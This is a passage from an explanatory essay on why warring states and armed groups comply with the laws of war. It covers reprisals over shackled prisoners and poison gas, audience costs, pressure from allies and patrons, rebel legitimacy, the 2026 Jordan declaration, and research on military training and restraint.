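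Britain's allies were uneasy. In *Bruce to Curtin* (1942), Bruce, Australia's representative in London, protested that Churchill had left him out of the War Cabinet meetings on the question. The Australian government had "little faith in value of reprisals" and worried about its prisoners in Japanese hands. It also doubted that Britain could outdo Nazi Germany in cruelty.

The two governments negotiated through the ICRC and Switzerland, which was the protecting power. According to the editors' notes to a second cable from Bruce, Germany wanted an unconditional guarantee that British troops would never tie prisoners, while Britain insisted that they sometimes had to in the heat of battle. The Wairarapa Times-Age (1942) reported from London that the Swiss had suggested in early December that both sides unshackle their prisoners on the 15th. Britain and Canada did so on the 12th, without requiring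 Germany to do the same.

Germany kept its order in force for another eleven months. NZETC's *Prisoners of War*, a New Zealand official history, describes how the shackling became symbolic while German officials hid this from their political leaders. Allied governments kept it out of the newspapers so that those leaders would not find out, and therefore could not fully reassure the prisoners' families. By August 1943 only Hitler still seemed to need persuading. An ICRC negotiator obtained a promise that the practice would stop, and it did on 22 November 1943.

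Historians explain Britain's retreat differently. Malpass stresses public opinion in Britain and the Dominions. Vance (1995), in *Men in Manacles*, credits the Canadian government, whose soldiers made up most of the Dieppe captives. A short passage in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* attributes the end of the whole cycle to the organisation's constant efforts. These explanations are compatible, because public opinion and Canada gave Britain reasons to stop, and the neutral proposal let it stop without appearing to give in to Germany.

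The British reprisal failed to change German conduct. It put another 1,376 men in chains, Germany threatened to triple the number it had shackled, and the Germans went on shackling prisoners long after Britain had stopped. In the basic repeated game, mutual violation hurts both sides equally, but Germany held about 90,000 British prisoners and Britain held only 23,000 Germans. Britain also held 262,000 Italians, but Berlin was unlikely to change course for their sake. Many people in Britain also disliked seeing their government punish helpless men, while Hitler did not have to answer to public opinion in the same way. After reading a report on reprisals in the First World War, Churchill had already concluded that Britain should avoid them because German counter-reprisals would probably go further than the British public would tolerate.

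The original offence was also a poor trigger for retaliation, because the convention did not say whether soldiers could tie a prisoner's hands during a raid, and London denied the existence of an order that the Germans said they had found. Germany's first threat, in September, had at least led Britain to give an assurance. But after commandos tied up more prisoners on Sark, Germany could read that assurance as a lie, even if nobody in London had ordered the binding.

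Reciprocity did work in a parallel negotiation over wounded prisoners. An exchange had collapsed in October 1941 with the hospital ships already waiting, and Germany then refused to discuss another unless the numbers were equal. After the Allies captured many more Germans in their North African victories, Germany reopened the talks in 1943. Later that year the two sides exchanged more than 5,000 British and American prisoners for more than 5,000 Germans. Unlike the shackling, the exchange gave each government something it wanted, and neither had to prove who had broken the rules first.

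### Poison gas in two world wars

At The Hague in 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, at the Second Battle of Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied lines. Germany claimed that it had kept its promise because it had not used projectiles. Britain and France began using gas as soon as they could, at first also from cylinders. According to the IILJ draft, France was the first to break the explicit ban on gas shells, in February 1916. By 1918 both sides used gas routinely.

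Retaliation did not restore the rule, partly because the rule banned only one way of delivering gas. Germany could start chemical warfare and still have a legal argument, though a weak one, and by the time France fired its shells there was little left of the rule to protect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 drew a much clearer line by banning all use of poison gas in war. Several major powers, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, ratified it on the condition that it would no longer bind them towards an enemy that used gas first, which kept retaliation available as a penalty.

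In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had large stocks of gas or the means to make it, but apart from a few isolated incidents they did not use it against one another on the battlefield, even when facing defeat. Moral revulsion does not explain Germany's restraint, because its leadership murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, a great many of them with gas.

Deterrence is the obvious explanation. In 1942 Churchill publicly warned that Britain would answer a German gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on Germany, and in 1943 Roosevelt made a similar threat on behalf of all the Allies. Gas also fits the conditions of the repeated game unusually well, because a large attack is hard to hide or to blame on undisciplined troops, and the victim can reply within days. Morrow adds that individual soldiers may not undermine restraint on gas as they can undermine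 the protection of prisoners, because they would rather run a small risk of a gas attack than fight on a battlefield where both sides use gas all the time.

The best evidence for deterrence is which enemies states chose to attack with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not retaliate with gas. Iraq later used it against Iran, which did not respond with gas until later in that war, and then on a much smaller scale.

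Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist, offered a different explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He compared gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, where Britain and Germany also had reasons to hold back at the start of the war. Restraint soon collapsed in those two areas but held for gas. Legro attributed the difference to military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about how to fight. The German navy believed in submarine attacks on shipping and the Royal Air Force in strategic bombing, so both services pushed against the restrictions on them. Neither country's army had made gas central to its plans. The German army relied on rapid movement, and gas could contaminate ground its own troops had to cross.

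Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that states singled out gas because decades of treaties and public condemnation had made it a forbidden weapon in a way that high explosives and fire were not. Burning a city with incendiary bombs also invites retaliation and kills civilians just as horribly, but the fear of retaliation did not prevent it. Leaders who considered using gas had to justify themselves to reluctant officers and to the public, and they treated its first use as a dramatic step.

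The hard cases give conflicting evidence about whether deterrence or the taboo kept armies from using gas. In 1940 Britain planned to spray gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches, so the taboo was apparently not strong enough to rule out first use when the country's survival was at stake. But in 1945 the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of Iwo Jima, although American planners had considered it. The taboo explains that decision better than deterrence does, because Japan had little means of retaliating.

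Deterrence is still the most convincing explanation of why Germany and its European enemies did not use gas on each other, mainly because states did use it on people who could not retaliate in kind. But deterrence had less temptation to overcome than it might seem. In the terms of the repeated game, Legro's argument means that T was not much larger than R, since generals who saw little use for gas gave up little by not using it. Price's argument helps explain why all sides had the same understanding of what was off limits. If armies had wanted gas as badly as air forces wanted to bomb cities, the threat of retaliation might have failed, as it did with bombing.

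### Why the treaties turned against reprisals

The Hague Conventions did not mention reprisals. Wylie and Cameron (2018), in *The impact of the First World War I on the law*, explain that delegates considered reprisals an essential deterrent but did not want to endorse something so distasteful. Arbitrators later set some limits in the 1928 Naulilaa case between Portugal and Germany. They held that a lawful reprisal had to follow a violation by the other state and a warning, and had to be proportionate to the wrong.

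Governments in the First World War had far more freedom than that. In 1916 and 1917 Germany sent some 30,000 French and 2,000 British prisoners to special camps with deliberately harsh conditions. It allowed uncensored letters from these camps to reach the men's families, hoping the families would pressure their governments. France gave way and stopped holding German prisoners in camps in North Africa. Britain did not believe it had broken any rule and refused to change its policy, so its men stayed in the camps longer.

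By 1917 Germany, France and Britain were all making prisoners work near the front, often within range of their own side's guns. The three governments eventually agreed to move prisoners thirty kilometres back from the front, and reprisals may have helped bring about that agreement. But the governments kept using prisoners for war work and threatening each other over alleged breaches. Wylie and Cameron conclude that reprisals mainly served whichever state was more powerful or more ruthless. France was weaker than Germany in this respect because it held fewer prisoners.

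These cases show several reasons for the later bans. A reprisal punishes people who did not commit the original violation and usually cannot stop it. The side that carries it out also judges whether a violation took place. According to the historian Isabel Hull, whom Wylie and Cameron cite, France tended to act on reports by neutral camp inspectors, while Germany relied on its army's unverified suspicions. In repeated-game terms, the German policy was much more vulnerable to false alarms. A government also cannot undo the shooting of prisoners if the rumour that prompted it turns out to be false.

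A reprisal can also turn into revenge. On 15 August 1945, after hearing their emperor announce Japan's surrender, Japanese officers near Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. They were acting under a wartime law that allowed the death penalty for air raids on Japan. The colonel who led them later testified that the law was meant to discourage further raids, but after the surrender there were no more raids to discourage.

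States closed off most of these options in stages. Protocol I extended the bans on reprisals in the 1929 and 1949 conventions to cover the enemy's civilian population. The 1949 conventions require states to respect them "in all circumstances", and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties confirms that a state cannot suspend humanitarian protections because another party has broken the treaty. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention removed the old right to reply in kind. Few options remain, chiefly some otherwise unlawful measures against enemy forces in combat. When Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998, however, it reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the protocol would otherwise forbid.

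### Whether reciprocity survives in practice

Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, thinks reciprocity still operates in war even though the lawyers removed it from the treaties. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), he points out that Britain and the United States objected to giving prisoner-of-war status to irregular fighters who might not treat captured soldiers the same way. Ukraine similarly presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as a standard it expects Russia to meet.

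Peeler's second article, the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), distinguishes three forms of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is a direct exchange between enemies, such as the regular prisoner swaps between Russia and Ukraine. Diffuse reciprocity is the expectation that good conduct will bring trust and respect over time, perhaps from someone other than the enemy. Strategic reciprocity is restraint for practical advantages, including a stronger claim to decent treatment for one's own soldiers later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some American officials argued that terrorists who ignored the Geneva Conventions were not entitled to their protection. John McCain, a senator and former prisoner of war, replied that the United States should follow the rules anyway, partly to preserve its own claim to their protection in future wars. Peeler observes that both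 sides assumed reciprocity mattered.

The case against relying on reciprocity dates back to the founders of the ICRC, who feared that the wounded would lose their protection whenever the enemy behaved badly. Conditional rules also give every government an excuse to break them, since in a long war each side can nearly always find some earlier crime by the other. These rules offer the least protection to the people in most danger, because an army that regards its enemies as subhuman, or holds thousands of their men while they hold none of its own, has little reason to expect or fear anything in return. Peeler accepts part of this argument, writing that the worst violations often happen when one side stops treating the other as worthy of mutual restraint.

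Peeler's evidence is stronger for specific reciprocity, because prisoner exchanges need two willing sides with something to trade. Morrow finds that enemies match each other's conduct more closely when both have ratified a treaty, which also suggests that law and reciprocity can reinforce each other. Diffuse reciprocity is harder to test. If it includes any hope of approval from allies or the public, almost every case of compliance could count as an example, and many of those cases might be better described as concern for reputation.

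The two sides disagree less about the law than they seem to. Peeler does not want to bring back reprisals against prisoners, and the treaties allow some responses to a violation. A government whose soldiers are mistreated in enemy camps may not retaliate against the prisoners it holds, but it may publicise the abuse, cut off trade, and withhold favours that no treaty requires.

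## Reputation and pressure from states outside the war

A government at war usually needs support at home, and often foreign weapons, loans and votes at the United Nations. If enough of the people who provide these care how it fights, they can respond to violations by withholding them, even when the enemy is too weak to retaliate. Reputation could therefore restrain some of the armies that reciprocity does not.

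A reputation for keeping the rules can also affect the enemy's soldiers. In the spring of 1945 many German troops fled west to surrender to the Americans and British, because they expected worse treatment as Soviet prisoners. Rebels have a further reason to care about their reputation, since they may want other governments to recognise them as the rulers of a state.

### When a broken promise is expensive

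Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for openly breaking a public commitment. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in a 1994 article about military threats. A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down loses standing with voters, so the other country has some reason to take the threat seriously. The same reasoning applies to a treaty if the leader made the promise publicly, people can see the breach and tell who is responsible, and those who object can punish it.

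The abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq shows how much the reaction to a breach depends on people seeing it. In January 2004 the American military announced in a brief statement that it was investigating the mistreatment of detainees, and few people noticed. On 28 April CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers humiliating naked prisoners, which caused outrage around the world. Voters still re-elected President George W. Bush that November. The pressure came through Congress, which in 2005 passed John McCain's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees after the Senate backed it by 90 votes to 9.

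Researchers disagree about how often audience costs matter. Michael Tomz found in survey experiments that people thought less of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that this is partly because leaders foresee these costs and keep their commitments vague. Treaties are harder to keep vague than threats, though terms like "military necessity" and "proportionate" leave a good deal of room for interpretation. A breach in AI development, such as a skipped safety test, would be hard to see because there would be nothing to photograph.

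### Whether foreign voters care

Much of the theory assumes that the public in powerful democracies will favour foreign forces that obey the law. Researchers tested this in 2019 on 2,009 people in the United States, 2,198 in the United Kingdom and 2,051 in France, using quotas to make each sample resemble that country's adult population.

All participants read about an unnamed country where an armed opposition group was fighting the government. For each side, the text mentioned recent reports that its forces were either "following" or "violating" international laws on fighting, chosen at random. The wording was otherwise identical. The researchers also varied whether the government was democratic and whether the rebels wanted to secede or take over the country, but neither detail significantly changed the effect of compliance.

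Respondents then rated how each side was fighting. On the scale below, 0 is strong disapproval, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong approval.

| Country | Government violates | Government complies | Rebels violate | Rebels comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Compliance raised average approval by 21% to 55%, a large effect for a one-word change. In absolute terms, it moved people from mild disapproval to slightly above neutral. The researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on the other side's conduct, so a violator probably would not have won these respondents over by pointing to the enemy's crimes, as armies often do to justify themselves.

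The effects on policy were smaller. Respondents rated economic measures on a scale from 1 (strong support for sanctions) to 7 (strong support for aid), with 4 meaning do nothing. The average was 5.0 in all three countries for a government that complied, and between 4.2 and 4.6 for one that violated the law. The average respondent was therefore less generous to violators but still leaned slightly toward aid rather than sanctions. Few respondents wanted to send troops to help either side, though American support for intervening on behalf of the rebels rose from 8.5% to 16% when the rebels complied.

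A follow-up in March 2024 tested whether people still cared about the law when their own interests were at stake. The 549 American participants were told that the war mattered a lot or a little to American security and trade, and that getting involved would cost a lot or a little. Compliance raised approval of the government more when the war mattered a lot to American interests (from 0.35 to 0.55) than when it mattered little (from 0.43 to 0.53). For the rebels, compliance made no significant difference when the war mattered little. The sample was small for a design with so many combinations, so the overall result, a rise from 0.39 to 0.54 for the government, is more reliable than the difference between the two levels of American interest.

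Neither survey described the violator as friendly. The researchers left formal alliances for future work, but foreign opinion may matter most between allies, because a country can withhold more from an ally than from other countries. Voters can also be much more forgiving of their own side. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

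The researchers acknowledge that people who respond to true reports may also respond to false ones. Their respondents read one undisputed sentence about each side, while real audiences hear each army accuse the other. Governments also do not always act on public sympathy. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force there to 270 people.

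### How the United States restrained German submarines

The First World War offers a clearer example of an outside government changing how a war was fought. On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. The United States was neutral. President Woodrow Wilson protested, and Germany became more careful about passenger ships.

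In March 1916 a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, a French ferry with Americans on board. Germany first denied responsibility, but investigators found fragments of a German torpedo. Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. On 4 May Germany promised that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning them and saving the people on board, unless the ships tried to flee or resist.

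This case met all the conditions for audience costs. Germany had made a public promise, a violation would leave wreckage and witnesses, and the United States could enter the war. Germany largely kept the promise for nine months. But its naval staff calculated that unrestricted attacks could force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could make much difference. Germany resumed them on 1 February 1917, and the United States declared war in April.

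American pressure restrained German submarine attacks until Germany's leaders decided they could win the war before American punishment took effect. The United States carried out its threat, which helped defeat Germany but did not save the ships that submarines sank in 1917.

### Allies and trading partners

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, looked for the same kind of pressure in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It argues that an outside state will coerce a warring one only if it has both the will and the means. Democracies that value the rule of law are more likely to have the will. Allies, trading partners and fellow members of international organisations have the means, because they provide benefits they can threaten to withdraw.

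The article therefore predicted that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions would be more likely to spare civilians if they had relatively strong democratic partners. The statistical tests strongly supported this. A later paper, *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, emphasizes partners that have themselves ratified the treaties. The two explanations overlap considerably because strong democratic partners have often ratified too.

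These results may help explain why Valentino and colleagues found no effect of treaty membership over the same years. If membership restrains only states with the right partners, its average effect across all members could be close to zero. The treaties would then be useful mainly as a standard for outsiders to enforce.

But governments with close ties to democracies may kill fewer civilians for other reasons, such as being richer or less inclined to fight wars of conquest. Ties are also only an indirect measure of pressure. An ally may never need to make an effective threat openly, so historians may find little record of it.

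The theory also doesn't explain why the strongest states would comply, since a state can be coerced only by those it needs, and the strongest states need others least. When Britain and the United States were burning German and Japanese cities, neither had a stronger democratic ally likely to object.

### Rebels who want recognition

Rebels cannot ratify the Geneva Conventions, and the government they are fighting usually calls them criminals. Some rebels still try to show that they follow the laws of war. In *Compliant Rebels* (2015), Hyeran Jo compared rebel groups in civil wars since 1989 on whether they killed civilians, used child soldiers and let the ICRC visit their prisoners. Groups behaved better when they wanted legitimacy from people who cared about such conduct. Signs that a group wanted this legitimacy included a political wing, a claim to a state of its own, and foreign sponsors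 concerned with human rights.

The explanation is plausible, though a group with a political wing may also be better organised and have more control over its fighters. That control could explain some of the restraint that Jo attributes to the search for legitimacy.

Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, gives rebels something close to ratification by letting them sign a public Deed of Commitment. In the first deed, groups renounce anti-personnel mines, and some fifty have signed it. Later deeds cover protecting children, sexual violence and health care, among other subjects. Leaders often sign in the room in Geneva's town hall where states signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864.

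Signatories also agree to report on their compliance and to let Geneva Call visit and check. Rebels who sign the deed therefore accept more monitoring than most states do, since most states have not accepted the authority of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. A government can still obstruct the checks by refusing to let Geneva Call travel to rebel territory. The selection problem also applies here, because groups that never used mines can sign without giving anything up.

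The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed the deed on mines in 2001, while fighting for the south of Sudan, and South Sudan became independent ten years later. After civil war broke out there in December 2013, government soldiers, many of them from the former rebel army, massacred civilians in the capital. The deed covered only mines, so the killings did not violate it, but they suggest that recognition is a poor long-term incentive, because other states rarely withdraw it once they have granted it.

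Good conduct may not earn recognition. Bridget Coggins studied twentieth-century secessionist movements and found that the great powers' own interests strongly influenced which ones became states. Some groups also want a reputation for brutality. The Islamic State filmed its killings of prisoners to frighten its enemies and attract recruits, so publicity encouraged its violations.

### Unclear blame and forgiving patrons

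On 17 October 2023 an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza killed a large number of people. Palestinian officials blamed an Israeli air strike, Israel blamed a misfired Palestinian rocket, and within hours Jordan cancelled a summit with President Joe Biden. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Israel was not responsible, and Human Rights Watch found that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket, but by then many outsiders had already decided whom to blame. A warring side gains less from restraint if outsiders will blame it anyway, and confusion about who is responsible helps those who break the rules.

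Even when the facts are clear, a patron may tolerate violations by a client it needs. In March 1984 the United States publicly condemned Iraq for using chemical weapons against Iran. But it was also helping Iraq avoid defeat, and that November it restored full diplomatic relations. Iraq went on using gas. The United States had the means to punish Iraq, but it cared more about stopping Iran.

An ally can also doubt a patron's threat to cut off all weapons, because carrying it out would risk the ally's defeat. A threat to withhold one type of bomb is more believable but puts less pressure on the ally, and an ally with several suppliers can buy elsewhere.

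### A promise by 133 states

The Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War, which 133 states issued in Jordan in December 2026, is an attempt to make this pressure more regular. According to Federalna's *Stotinu trideset i tri zemlje postigle dogovor* (2026), the states promised to review support for warring parties, and to do so consistently for every party in every conflict. If they meant it, the promise would cover their own clients, where outside pressure has usually failed.

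The declaration came out of the Global IHL Initiative, which Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched with the ICRC in September 2024. The initiative had 89 member states a year later (Global IHL Initiative, joint statement, 2025) and 118 by mid-August 2026. The ICRC's *Global Initiative to galvanise political commitment to international humanitarian law* explains that governments could join for free by contacting the organisation. More than 160 states helped develop practical guidance before the conference (ICRC, *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war*, 2026), so some governments took part without joining.

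Several important military powers have joined the initiative. China and France are founders, and the ICRC's *Communiqué on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2025) also lists Britain, Germany, Egypt, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia among its supporters. That list is also a reason for caution, because states evidently did not need a clean record to join. UN investigators have accused Ethiopian forces of war crimes in Tigray and have said that air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen may have been war crimes.

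Israel and Myanmar have not signed the declaration, according to AsiaOne's *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026), a Reuters story that says other key states are also missing but does not name them. Israel also stayed away from the conference. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel skips Jordan's conference on humanity in war* quotes the Israeli foreign ministry's complaint that the initiative was "concerned primarily with a single context", meaning Gaza. Speakers also discussed Sudan, but Gaza received most of the attention. The promise to treat all conflicts alike is partly a response to this kind of objection, but only the members' later decisions can show whether the response is a good one.

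The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said the 133 states represent over 80% of the world's population. India has nearly 18% and the United States about 4%, so if she is right, at least one of them must have joined. The American position matters more for the promise on military support, because the United States supplied 43% of the world's exports of major arms in 2020–24, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. France, China and Germany together supplied about 21%.

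Xinhua reports that the states see implementation, rather than gaps in the law, as the main problem, and that they agreed to keep cooperating. But the published accounts of the declaration describe no way to enforce the promise. Neither Xinhua nor Federalna mentions a deadline for the reviews, a duty to publish them or a penalty for failing to carry them out. A government could review its arms sales in private and change nothing, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its word. So although the promise was public, audience costs are unlikely.

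Governments have used this discretion in recent reviews of arms sales to Israel. In February 2024 the Biden administration began requiring written assurances that countries receiving American weapons would use them lawfully. In its report that May, the administration said it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with the laws of war, but it accepted Israel's assurances as credible. It kept supplying weapons, apart from a shipment of large bombs that Biden had paused separately. The Trump administration dropped the requirement in 2025. Britain went further in September 2024, suspending about 30 of its 350 export licences for Israel because of a clear risk that the equipment might be used in serious violations. It mostly exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, arguing that stopping them would disrupt the whole international programme.

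Binding law can reduce that discretion. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 prohibits a member from exporting weapons if it knows they will be used for war crimes, and requires it to refuse exports when there is an overriding risk of serious violations. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, after three campaign groups sued. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told ministers to reassess the export licence under the legal criteria and kept the ban in place until they had.

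## Military training and discipline

Reciprocity and reputation both depend on somebody outside an army finding out what it did. A soldier alone with a prisoner at night has little to fear from either, because the enemy and foreign voters may never learn what happened. Any restraint must come from his own army, through what it taught him, what his comrades expect of him, and what his superiors would do if they found out. Training and discipline matter most for rules that individual soldiers have many opportunities to break, such as those protecting prisoners and civilians.

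### How a treaty rule reaches a soldier

The 1949 Geneva Conventions require states to include the laws of war in military instruction. Hoffman, writing for the Crimes of War website, says political and military leaders are ultimately responsible for this training. The treaties let each state choose how to train its forces. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* traces this to an old assumption that spreading knowledge of the law would help prevent violations.

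Few soldiers read treaties, so armies turn them into manuals and rules of engagement. A military manual sets out how the state interprets its obligations, mainly for officers and lawyers. Rules of engagement tell the troops in a particular operation when they may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, the law bans attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, which is hard to judge quickly. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States set a specific threshold by requiring its air commanders to get approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and he approved them all. Protocol I also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the advisers cannot overrule them.

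Ordinary soldiers mostly learn the laws of war as drills. American troops handle prisoners by the "five S's": search them, silence them, segregate them, speed them to the rear and safeguard them. An exhausted soldier can follow this routine without remembering the Geneva Conventions. It also gets prisoners away from the men who were fighting them an hour earlier, who have the strongest motive for revenge.

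Armies back up the drills and orders with courts-martial, in which they try their own members. Commanders can be guilty too, if they knew or should have known about their soldiers' crimes and did nothing. Military investigators can question the unit and seize its records, which no outsider can do. But a unit that reports a massacre disgraces itself. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and the army at first reported a successful battle. A full investigation began only a year later, after a former soldier wrote to members of Congress. Courts-martial convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley, who served less than four years, mostly under house arrest.

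### The case for orders and punishment

The ICRC has taught the laws of war to soldiers for decades. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004) examined what influences fighters' behaviour and whether the ICRC's teaching methods took account of it. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard reviewed historical and psychological research and used three surveys. For the first, they reanalysed answers from some 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones. For the second, they questioned around a hundred current or former fighters in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia). For the third, they questioned most of the ICRC delegates who taught the law.

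People in every region agreed that war should have limits. They agreed less on specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Fighters who accepted a rule in principle gave many reasons for breaking it, including that the enemy had broken it first or that a people fighting for survival could not risk obeying it.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that sadists commit few of the violations of the laws of war. Most soldiers follow their group and shift responsibility to their superiors. Violations seemed to result less often from criminal orders than from the lack of a clear order not to commit them, or from a hint that nobody would mind.

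Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard therefore advised the ICRC to spend less effort persuading individual soldiers and more influencing their commanders. They said armies should train their troops, give strict orders and punish even minor offences, before worse ones come to seem normal. They distrusted moral appeals because people can stretch a moral value to fit what they have done. A soldier can more easily convince himself that shooting a prisoner was justified than that it was legal.

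The surveys recorded what people said they would do, which is weak evidence of how they would act in battle. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard also did not compare armies that punished violations with armies that did not. Their argument for orders and sanctions relies heavily on older research into conformity and obedience, including Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. That research shows that orders strongly influence what people do, but it gives no reason to expect that the orders will be good.

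### The case for values and comrades

In 2018 the ICRC published a successor study, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War*, which disagreed with its predecessor about moral appeals. It drew together fieldwork by six scholars on eight armed organisations, including rebels in Colombia, jihadists in Mali and armed cattle-keepers in South Sudan. For regular armies, the political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army.

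The central idea is socialisation, which *Socialization and violence* (Checkel, 2017) defines as the process through which people adopt the norms and rules of a community. People can adopt these more or less deeply. One soldier leaves a prisoner unharmed because he might get caught, another because his comrades would think less of him, and a third because he does not see himself as someone who kills prisoners. Only the third has a reason to hold back when he is sure that nobody will find out.

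Soldiers in both armies took the threat of punishment under their own country's law much more seriously than punishment under the laws of war. But Terry and McQuinn report that informal norms and "army values", such as courage and respect, influenced them even more than the threat of punishment did. Soldiers who ignore these values may lose promotions and the respect of colleagues, even though an army does not enforce the values in court.

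In an experiment on the influence of law and comrades, Bell asked Australian soldiers whether their commander should attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some soldiers received no further information. Others read that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers turned against the attack most strongly when they had read both opinions. The lower ranks responded less to either one. In a related experiment, Bell varied the share of comrades who objected to an operation, and found that increases beyond half made less and less difference. So an army may be able to change a unit's behaviour without converting everyone in it.

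The quality of the training also mattered. Soldiers learned best from a mix of briefings, discussions, case studies and field exercises, and they wanted instructors who had faced hard choices in combat. Soldiers in both armies gave poor ratings to instruction by military legal officers, whom they saw as outsiders from headquarters. Junior soldiers paid most attention to the example of the corporals and sergeants directly above them.

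Officers at Australia's Royal Military College found that classroom lessons can hold up badly under stress. During a week-long exercise with little food or sleep, instructors tried to draw cadets into simulated crimes, and many went along. The cadets were shocked when they later heard recordings of themselves. In a Norwegian experiment published in 2001, forty-four officer cadets who had gone five days without sleep received orders to fire on what they thought were dummies in a camp. The targets were living people, who had begun to move, and the organisers had secretly disabled the rifles. Twenty-six cadets tried to shoot. Sixteen of the others had noticed that the people were alive, but only one of them tried to warn the rest.

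Kaplan and Bell, who both contributed to the 2018 study, acknowledge in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* that it was not a fully controlled analysis. Most of its evidence on regular armies comes from interviews and answers to questions about imaginary situations, so it is no better than the 2004 study at showing what soldiers do in combat. The two studies' practical advice also differs fairly little. In the 2018 study, Terry and McQuinn still want armies to put the law into their orders and punish violations, but they add that soldiers should learn why the rules exist and come to see them as part of being a good soldier. That addition seems right for soldiers nobody is watching, since orders and punishments can do little about conduct that superiors never discover. But the earlier worry about values is still serious, because loyalty and courage are army values too, and soldiers can use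 them to excuse a crime.

### How far training changes officers' views

A commander who decides to use force usually wants to win, to protect his own troops and to protect civilians. Bell calls the conflict among these aims the "combatant's trilemma". Ratner, in *How to Train Your Dragoon*, illustrates it with an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An air strike would destroy the outpost and keep the troops safe, but it might kill the family. An assault on foot would protect the family but risk soldiers' lives. Leaving the outpost alone would protect everyone, but the enemy would still hold it.

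In research he summarised for the ICRC in 2024, Bell put dilemmas of this kind to 1,126 trainee US Army officers. They came from three programmes that teach the same rules. West Point, the army's academy, gives cadets four years of full-time military education. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School takes three months. Bell surveyed trainees at the start or the end of each programme, and surveyed civilian university students for comparison.

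The table shows how seniors differed from first-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC, according to Ratner's account.

| Dilemma | West Point | ROTC |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian to accomplish a mission | Less approval | Less approval |
| Killing a civilian to save a soldier | From mostly in favour to mostly opposed | No change |
| Risking one's own unit to limit civilian deaths | More willing | Almost no change |

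Civilian students' views stayed the same throughout university, so age alone does not explain the change in the cadets' views. Even part-time training apparently makes future officers less willing to kill civilians to accomplish a mission. But it had little effect on their willingness to kill civilians to save their own soldiers, which only the four-year programme clearly changed. The ICRC likewise says that the desire to protect one's troops and the desire to gain a military advantage work against the training.

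People who choose West Point may differ from those who choose ROTC. Bell found that first-year cadets in both programmes gave similar answers, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Students who want to live under military rules for four years may be more willing to adopt the army's views, however they answer on arrival. Bell also compared new cadets with a different group about to graduate, so some of the change could arise because cadets who disliked what they were learning had left.

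Cadets also bring other beliefs to their training. *The moral foundations of restraint* (Bell, Gift and Monten, 2022) linked future officers' attitudes towards protecting civilians to their party allegiance, which many had presumably formed before joining the military.

The surveys also do not show which part of a West Point education accounts for the difference. Bell uses "training" to cover the laws of war, military ethics and military law together, and West Point cadets also spend four years living among officers whose careers they hope to copy. If daily life in the institution matters more than the lectures, an army could not get the same result by adding a few hours of law to a short course. Ratner points out that West Point is also the army's most expensive way to train young officers.

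### From attitudes to conduct

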